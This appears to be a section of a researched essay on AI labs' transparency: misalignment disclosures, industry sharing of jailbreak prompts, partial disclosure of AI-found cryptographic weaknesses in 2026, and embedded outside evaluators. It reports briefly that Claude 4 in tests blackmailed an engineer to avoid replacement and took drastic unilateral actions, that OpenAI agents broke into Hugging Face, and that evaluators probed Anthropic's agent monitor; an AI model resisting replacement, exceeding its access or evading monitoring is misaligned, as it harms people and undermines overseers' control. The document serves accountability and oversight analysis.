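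OpenAI then acknowledged that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand", as quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Misalignment here means unintended behaviour by an AI system. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting it within weeks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

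### When labs publish bad news about themselves

Labs sometimes publish embarrassing findings. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude 4 that the model could lock users out of systems or email journalists and the police when a test gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing and told it to take initiative. In another test it tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Other companies' models also resorted to blackmail when Anthropic ran similar tests on them, but many news stories treated the behavior as a fault peculiar to Claude. Anthropic had looked for a common problem and took most of the blame for it, which gives other labs a reason not to look.

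Anthropic also stood to gain from the disclosure, because it sells itself as the careful lab and argues for regulation, and evidence of danger supports both positions. The finding is no less useful to the public, but its disclosure is weaker evidence that Anthropic would publish a result that didn't benefit it. A better test would be whether Anthropic published a result that undermined its own safety claims and helped its competitors.

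OpenAI's economic research is a different kind of counterexample, because the company published unfavorable findings but did not highlight them. In August 2026, less than a year after Cunningham's complaint became public, OpenAI released a report that found no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee. The report also showed that total use by business customers had hardly grown between October and December 2025. Fortune (2026) described such findings as buried, and the chart of business use was on page 26. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, instead emphasized how heavily early-career employees used AI.

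OpenAI also invites outside economists to join the team part-time and lead their own work. Economists with university posts can resist pressure more easily than full-time employees, especially if their agreements let them publish without the company's approval.

### What self-driving-car companies do with crash data

Companies that make self-driving cars face a similar choice. Sharing records of crashes and near-crashes could make every company's cars safer, but companies rarely share more than the law requires. The law often requires little more than the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. The missing details matter because driving systems learn from unusual situations. In one earlier test, systems trained on too few unusual situations scored only 12.8 per cent on a standard measure of how many objects they detected.

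For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees who worked with crash data and found two barriers to sharing it that earlier research had missed. First, crash datasets are expensive to assemble and reveal how a company improves its models, so even sharing them between departments causes political trouble. Second, the employees regarded safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage rather than a public good. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that better sharing tools will not be enough, because the companies lack a reason to share.

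AI labs have comparable material. A large collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is costly to build and reveals how those safeguards work. But a car company can charge for safety because passengers want a car that will not crash, while the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on everyone, so one customer has little reason to pay more to make it slightly less likely. Commercial secrecy is therefore likely to be stronger around everyday reliability than around catastrophic risk. The two overlap, however, because a method that stops a model from running unauthorised tasks saves a customer money and also helps people keep control of a much more powerful system.

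Secrecy is also easier for a lab, because a model that misbehaves in a private test leaves only the lab's own records, while a crash on a public road has witnesses and perhaps a police report. The study is small, with twelve interviewees. They handled the data every day, but their employers' executives may have had other reasons for withholding it.

One of the study's proposals is that car companies build a shared virtual platform of dangerous road situations without revealing how their own cars handle them. AI labs could similarly share the tests and attacks that cause models to fail while keeping their training methods private.

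### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The leading American labs already share some of this material with one another. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three kinds of information:

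- weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get around their safeguards;
- threats, such as groups trying to break into models or manipulate them;
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking or at helping to make biological weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a member may use information it receives, including testing models, improving safeguards and conducting safety research. It ties each purpose to safety or security. Safety and capability are hard to separate here too, because a lab that learns how well a rival's model can hack also learns something about the competition, and its staff will still know it when they return to product work.

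The channel lets a lab warn its competitors of an attack without publishing instructions for it or giving away valuable research to companies outside the group. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of attack prompts and improved safety procedures. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* credits the exchange with helping members make their models safer, and with producing guidance and test data on prompts that could serve both legitimate and dangerous ends in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum plans to include other leading AI companies.

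Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. They know the members, the categories and the permitted uses, but not the full agreement, how much each member has shared, how quickly the others acted on it, or what happens to a member that breaks the terms. The public progress report doesn't show whether a lab tells its rivals about every weakness it finds or almost none.

The labs also use the Forum to protect their business. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through it to detect Chinese competitors that used distillation to copy American models. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, and the others declined to comment. The companies call such copying a danger to national security, and American officials estimated that it cost the companies billions of dollars a year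 in profit. It may do both kinds of harm, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the information sharing serves security and how much protects profit.

The Forum wants to keep this exchange separate from reports to governments. It argues that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. That is probably true, especially for early warnings that may turn out to be nothing. But this separation also means that six companies could know about a serious weakness while the people who use their models do not. The Forum could reduce that problem by publishing how many weaknesses its members shared each quarter and how long each company took to fix them. These figures would be of little use to an attacker.

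## Announcing a finding while withholding the method

The Frontier Model Forum lets labs warn one another of a danger without telling the public. A lab can also make a partial disclosure, which means telling everyone that a finding exists but withholding how it was made or how to use it.

Coordinated disclosure of a software flaw normally ends in publication, often about 90 days after the researcher tells the maker. Anyone can then check that the flaw was real and that the patch works. A lab that makes a partial disclosure, by contrast, may publish the rest later or never, and until it does, readers have to take its word for what it found.

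This matters a great deal in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. A weakness in a widely used encryption method affects every product built on it, and no single owner can fix it, so thousands of organisations have to replace the method themselves. In 2026, Anthropic announced both harmless and more serious cryptographic findings, and handled them very differently.

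### July 2026: publishing everything

On 28 July, Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected users. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost of each at roughly $100,000 in computing.

One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message or website is authentic). NIST, the American standards agency, was considering it as a standard that would resist quantum computers. After experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, Mythos improved on the best known attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

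The other attack was on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who share a secret key. AES-128, the variant Mythos studied, scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos sped up the best attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. An attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which nobody could do.

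Neither attack threatened a system in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It then released both papers, a program that runs the HAWK attack, a record of the model's reasoning about AES, and some of the researchers' prompts. It held back the details of some newer results, such as an attack on a shortened version of another cipher, LEA, which it wanted to investigate further. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found an attack with immediate real-world effects, and thought the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

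### December 2026: announcing a weakness

The question became practical within months. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, according to the release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected, and that eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call to migrate.

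Three days later the two labs confirmed the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the mathematics, had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The labs had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, and said they would not publish how or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

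| | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the public learned | Both attacks in full, with their cost | That weaknesses exist, and that the post-quantum standards do not share them |
| Who learned more, or earlier | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners | The US government, the British cyber agency and at least one other company |
| What the labs withheld | Details of some newer results | The affected methods, the attacks, how the labs found them and the exact dates |
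| What a defender could do | Rerun the HAWK attack and redesign or drop the scheme | Move to post-quantum methods, without being able to test how urgent the move was |
| What an attacker could do | Nothing to systems in use, but copy the way Anthropic directed its model | Search for the same weaknesses, and store encrypted data to read later |
| What an ordinary reader could do | Follow a public debate among experts | Install updates and trust the people who had seen the findings |

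The comparison somewhat supports the view that Anthropic withheld the December findings out of caution. The prompts and the record of the model's reasoning that it released in July could have helped competitors, and a lab guided mainly by commercial secrecy would probably have withheld them. But both announcements advertised what the labs' models could do. The government also had a say in December, so the labs may not have chosen all of the secrecy.

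The December announcement is closest to L3 (delayed release) on Navaie's ladder, but the companies did not say when, or whether, they would release the rest. Choosing a date would be hard because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has the means. Publishing the attack could therefore expose old messages even after everyone had moved to new encryption methods.

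The same problem makes silence harmful, because every week that organisations kept using a weak method added to the data an adversary might later read. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Without the discovery dates, outsiders cannot judge whether the public could have been warned sooner.

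### Filling in the gaps

Partial disclosure also left people guessing what the warning was about. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, after showing it to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. The research was theoretical and threatened nothing in use. When the NSA issued its warning two days later, Matishak and Martin could not tell whether it referred to this work. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST's statement seemed to cover only the published research. The labs did not say publicly until 5 December that the lattice papers were unrelated to the warning.

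By then the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, had fallen sharply. Soghoian feared that frightened organisations would replace their encryption too hastily and take down important systems. He also noted that academic cryptographers had been largely silent, and understood that those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. If so, the academics whom Anthropic had wanted to include in July took little part in the public discussion in December.

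Outsiders did have some evidence besides the companies' word. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The labs also brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, a hurried change they would have had little reason to pay for if they thought the danger was remote. A presidential order in June, by comparison, had given American agencies until 2035 to finish.

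### The reported request for a pause

Choosing what to publish is separate from choosing what to investigate. The New York Times reported on 3 December that weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) adds in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it.

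A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), then reported that Google had paused too. Its two anonymous sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive work, limit how customers could use AI to find weaknesses, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had complied with the request. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

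The public therefore still cannot be sure what the agency asked for or what the labs agreed to. This secrecy is harder to justify than withholding the attacks. An adversary could perhaps use the news that American labs had stopped, but after newspapers printed it, official silence mainly kept the public from knowing who was deciding.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They argued that they need to test a model's code-breaking skill before release, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Altman was more accommodating in a podcast that aired the next day. Geo News quotes him as calling encryption a special case, in which the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

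The labs cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution in disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when people need time to assess a danger and fix it, but she opposes slowing research. She argues that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. If American labs stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses without defenders learning about them.

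Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on that interest. Part of her argument also counts against the labs, because if cryptography becomes trustworthy through decades of open scrutiny, tests with secret results contribute much less to that trust.

The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work, and a thief cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed. A pause therefore helps only if an adversary is more likely to steal the discovery than to make it independently. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind. If that estimate holds for cryptography, the pause has used up almost two thirds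 of the lead.

Another difficulty is that the NSA, if given a first look, might have a reason to delay a warning, because it can use a weakness to read foreign communications until someone repairs it. No public evidence shows that it delayed here, and VandeHei reports that it warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected.

### Whether an announcement shows rivals where to look

One objection to the central argument, raised earlier, is that a rival who hears that a method works knows the search for it is worth funding. The December case is a good test of this objection because outsiders began to narrow down the withheld method almost immediately.

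On the day of the warning, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, worked through the NSA's guidance in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He reasoned roughly as follows:

- The NSA attributed the news to AI companies and mentioned no advance in quantum computers, so the attack probably runs on ordinary ones.
- It told operators to look for several methods, including all elliptic curves except two larger ones. Elliptic curves are the mathematics behind many secure web connections, and the most common versions use 256-bit keys.
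- It accepted a larger curve, P-384, and an older method, RSA, as stopgaps, so these were probably in less trouble.

He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were likely broken or much weaker than people had thought. His inference may be wrong. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA did not say anyone had broken the listed methods, and that none of them is approved for national security systems. The list could partly repeat old policy.

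Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) recounts that by 5 December the rumours had moved from "encryption is broken" to the specific claim that an elliptic-curve key of N bits gives N/3 bits of security instead of N/2.

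Each bit of security doubles the attacker's work. If the rumour is right, a 256-bit key gives about 85 bits of security instead of 128, so an attack takes nearly nine trillion (2^43) times less work. The energy needed would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion, by Cook's rough estimates. Cryptographers would call such a cryptographic method broken because it is weaker than they believed, but the attack would be too expensive for a criminal to use on an ordinary bank account.

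Anthropic's July experiment suggests why even a bare announcement might help a rival. At first Claude made no serious attempt to improve on the AES attacks because it considered this impossible. It found new ideas after a researcher told it that models tend to give up for this reason and need a lot of prompting. A rival that knows somebody has succeeded can give its own model much better encouragement. Each July result cost $100,000, which many groups may be able to afford, though the December weaknesses may have cost far more to find.

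On the other hand, elliptic curves protect so much of the internet that any serious code-breaker would have studied them already. The announcement probably increased rivals' confidence more than it helped them choose a target. Knowing that more computing will bring results is still useful to them, and VandeHei reports that the labs thought they could plausibly break encryption if they spent enough on it.

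The objection is therefore partly right, and it weakens the premise that attackers and the public need mostly different information. Defenders need to know which methods are weak to decide what to replace first, and attackers can use the same information to decide where to look. The NSA could not urge people to move away from 256-bit curves without drawing attention to them. But once it had published guidance that an expert could interpret within hours, leaving the methods unnamed did little to hinder a capable attacker. It mainly hindered less expert defenders, who had to rely on blog posts and rumours.

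### Two precedents

The NSA had previously tried to influence what cryptographers published. Academic cryptography grew quickly in the 1970s, and the agency worried that papers would help foreign governments protect their messages or attack American ones. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers and journals could refuse. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented.

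The NSA objected to few papers, and the arrangement worked fairly well while most researchers saw little reason to defy it, but it could not keep a paper secret once someone disagreed. In 1989 Xerox decided not to publish a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. A reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. In the 1990s the American government turned to compulsory export controls on many encryption programs, which also failed, according to Geo News.

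The influenza papers of 2011 are a closer example of partial disclosure. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. Under its proposal, health officials and scientists who needed the details would get them privately.

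Nobody could make the private channel work, because governments would have had to decide quickly who deserved access, and export and freedom-of-information laws complicated the sharing. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised papers, which made it clearer that the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many had feared. The board then reversed its advice, though six of its eighteen voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full. Both papers had appeared by June.

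Defenders against bird flu wanted to know the mutations so that they could look for them in samples from infected birds. But a hospital can install post-quantum encryption without knowing how anyone would break the old kind. Partial disclosure is much easier to justify in the encryption case, because withholding the details harms defenders less. It is hardest to justify when the defence depends on the details, as when a filter maker needs the actual prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

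The 1981 system also depended on cooperation from nearly everyone able to produce a dangerous result. In the 1980s, most of those people worked at a fairly small number of American universities and companies. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, and said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." If AI can rediscover the weaknesses as easily as the July results were found, he is probably right about the long run. A year's delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to migrate.

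### Proving later what a lab knew

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their exact discovery dates. A lab can withhold such facts without asking for trust indefinitely by using a hash commitment. It publishes a cryptographic hash of a statement now and the statement itself later, so that readers can check that the statement hasn't changed. The Partnership on AI suggested this method for delayed conference papers.

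SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Anyone can compute the code from the text, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable text from its code or to find two texts with the same code.

Suppose a lab finds a weakness on 1 September and wants to be able to prove this the following year.

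1. It writes, "Our model found an attack on method X that reduces its security from 128 bits to 85", and adds a long string of random characters.
2. It computes the hash of the whole text and publishes only the hash, in a place that records the date reliably, such as a newspaper.
3. A year later, it publishes the sentence and the random characters. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the one in the newspaper.

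The random characters are essential because they create far too many possible versions for a rival to try. Without them, a rival who guessed that the sentence concerned one of 20 common methods and one of 128 possible levels of security would have only 2,560 versions to check. A laptop could hash them all in under a second and see which one matched.

If the hashes match, the lab must have had that exact text by the day the hash appeared. A match does not prove that the attack works, or that the lab found it rather than stole it. It also doesn't show whether the lab knew earlier, so a hash from September could not clear a lab accused of concealing a danger since June.

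A dishonest lab could also publish hashes of 20 different methods and later open only the one that turned out to be right. Nobody can force a lab to open a commitment it regrets. Numbering the hashes and promising to open all of them by a fixed date would make both problems easier to notice.

Publishing a hash on the day of a discovery might alert rivals. To avoid this, a lab could publish a hash of its full log of withheld findings every Monday, whether or not it had added anything. It would include new random characters each time so that the hash changed even when the log didn't. Outsiders would learn nothing from the routine, but they could later check how long the lab had withheld a finding. They would still have to trust the lab that the log was complete.

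Commitments also depend on the kind of mathematics that AI models are now attacking. Anthropic reported in July that Mythos had found a small improvement in attacks on SHA-1, an older hash function already unsafe for commitments. A lab that expected to keep a finding secret for many years would be safer publishing hashes from two unrelated functions, so that a weakness in one would not make the record worthless.

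### Models for selected users

In 2026 labs applied a similar approach to whole models. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article from April on companies restricting access to their most capable models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind, because of dual-use risks in cybersecurity and biological research. The public can read what a developer reports about such a model, but only approved users can try it.

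A lab can prove some of a restricted model's abilities without giving anyone access to the model. Anyone can run the HAWK program and watch it recover a key from a weakened version of the scheme. But the AES attack is too large to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. This kind of proof also works only for abilities a lab can demonstrate harmlessly. A working recipe for a pathogen would be convincing evidence of a model's skill in biology, but publishing it would cause the harm the restriction was meant to prevent. And no number of successes can show what a model is unable to do.

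When access is restricted, someone also has to decide who gets it. The labs appear to make most of these decisions, but VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He calls the government's approach to the encryption findings smart and proactive, but he compares the wider arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and is unsure why the government keeps it quiet.

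A lab could publish its criteria for approving users, the number of applications it refused and the kinds of organisation it accepted without helping attackers much. This information would help outsiders judge the lab's motives. If a lab restricts a hacking model for safety, the people who maintain free security software should be among the first approved, even though they cannot pay much. If the lab mainly approves its largest customers, the restriction looks more like a way to sell early access.

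## Letting outsiders check what the public cannot see

Anyone can rerun Anthropic's attack on HAWK, but labs cannot prove most of their safety claims that way. If the model and the test questions are secret, other scientists cannot repeat the work to check for mistakes.

Outside assessors can check some of what the public cannot see. They can find errors in a lab's analysis by reading its files, and if they can also run the model, they can repeat the tests. But assessors who rely on the lab's records will miss whatever the lab failed to record. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who thinks evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

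In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk about auditing AI safety. Labs rarely make structured claims that someone could verify or falsify, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor's signature is worth something partly because everyone knows which rules the auditor applied. Without such rules, an evaluator can only offer an expert opinion, and if the evidence behind it stays secret, other experts cannot improve on it.

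*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still argues for auditors, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Cotra's worry applies at every level, but it is less serious if evaluators publish their reasoning and as much of the evidence as they safely can.

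### Four audiences

The public mostly needs a conclusion, some idea of how certain it is, and the name of someone without a stake in the lab who has seen the evidence. Researchers need the method to criticise a test or try it on another model, so a summary that is enough for the public is nearly useless to them.

Regulators may have to act on what they learn, so they need incident reports and unredacted documents. They can force a lab to answer questions, but may not have staff who know its systems. A contracted evaluator may sit beside the lab's engineers and read their logs, but the evaluator sees only what the contract allows and cannot order the lab to do anything.

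### How embedded evaluation works

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model through a programming interface shortly before its release. They learned little this way about how the lab used AI in its own research, or whether anyone would notice if an AI agent escaped its restrictions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative already used in banks, nuclear plants and food factories. Embedded evaluators usually work inside the lab's offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work.

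METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, did most of the early work. METR says that in 2025 it reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

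### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026 Amodei promised embedded evaluators ongoing access, and Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. It offered evaluators as a remedy for both problems.

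Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. The most important change was that Anthropic could no longer veto publication (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), though it can still require some redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions to it, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

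METR's largest assessment so far shows how much a lab can remove without a veto. METR asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), these staff did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

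METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Its motive could have been to slow the race or to protect sales, the same ambiguity as in the GPT-4 report. In this case, though, METR has seen the hidden material and doesn't profit from Anthropic's sales. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential details.

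### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI set out its own principles in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they give the lab time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure if the delay has a limit, but without one a lab could keep a finding private by never finishing the fix.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Each has its own assignment:

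- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind any such attempt.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It chooses its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
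- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Apollo's assignment partly answers Cotra because it starts from claims that evidence could disprove, a design Apollo Research had proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire's assignment is further from an independent check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

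The labs' terms differ in several ways:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, documents and staff, though not without limits | Selected models, records and staff, agreed separately with each assessor |
| Scope | METR's assessments of risk | One assignment each; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything more it asks for |
| Control over publication | No veto | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
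| Redaction | Anthropic can require some; METR can disclose whether they affected its findings | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect |
| Payment | None to METR for its November assessment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | None to Transluce; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

The most serious restriction concerns internal-only models. Transluce will study at least one such model, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the public will hear only about released models. People can already test released models to some extent, so they will learn least about the models they cannot access. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce also wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

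Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If the logs don't settle the matter and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo cannot report what the engineer said, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can report facts that nobody wrote down.

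Critics thought the whole programme fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Apollo has the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This is a partial remedy, since readers who know the limits can at least give the result less weight.

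### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

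The point about authority is right, since Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. But METR's public criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the point about bias. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on an employee survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions. However, METR was criticising the report's argument, and it has not yet had to announce that Anthropic should stop something profitable.

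Charnock, Williams and colleagues want continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A lab that refused a request for information would have to give the evaluator its reasons. Serious concerns would go to the company's board and, if that failed, to a government body. OpenAI's pilots, by contrast, are limited to six weeks and four months. A fixed end date matters because a lab could loosen its safeguards the week after the evaluators leave.

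### Reporting a dangerous test without publishing it

Evaluators will never reach every model, so much still depends on what labs put in their own system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society. Their checklist has six parts:

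- **Relevance.** Which threat does the test concern, what score would raise or remove the concern, and what does a typical question look like?
- **Construction.** How many questions were there, and who or what graded the answers, by which criteria?
- **Elicitation.** Which version of the model did the lab test, with which safeguards switched on, and how hard did it try to get good answers?
- **Performance.** What were the scores, how uncertain are they, and how did they change under other conditions?
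- **Comparison.** How did people do on the same test, who were they, and if there were none, why not?
- **Interpretation.** What does the lab conclude, what result would have changed its mind, how long did it have to consider the results, and did anyone disagree?

Almost none of this would help a poisoner, but it would help readers interpret the scores. If the safeguards were on, for instance, a low score may reflect the safeguards rather than the model's abilities, and the model could be more dangerous once someone gets around them. OpenAI's report on its o3 model could mislead readers in a smaller way. OpenAI had changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic, and a reader who missed the change might compare the score with results from the original version.

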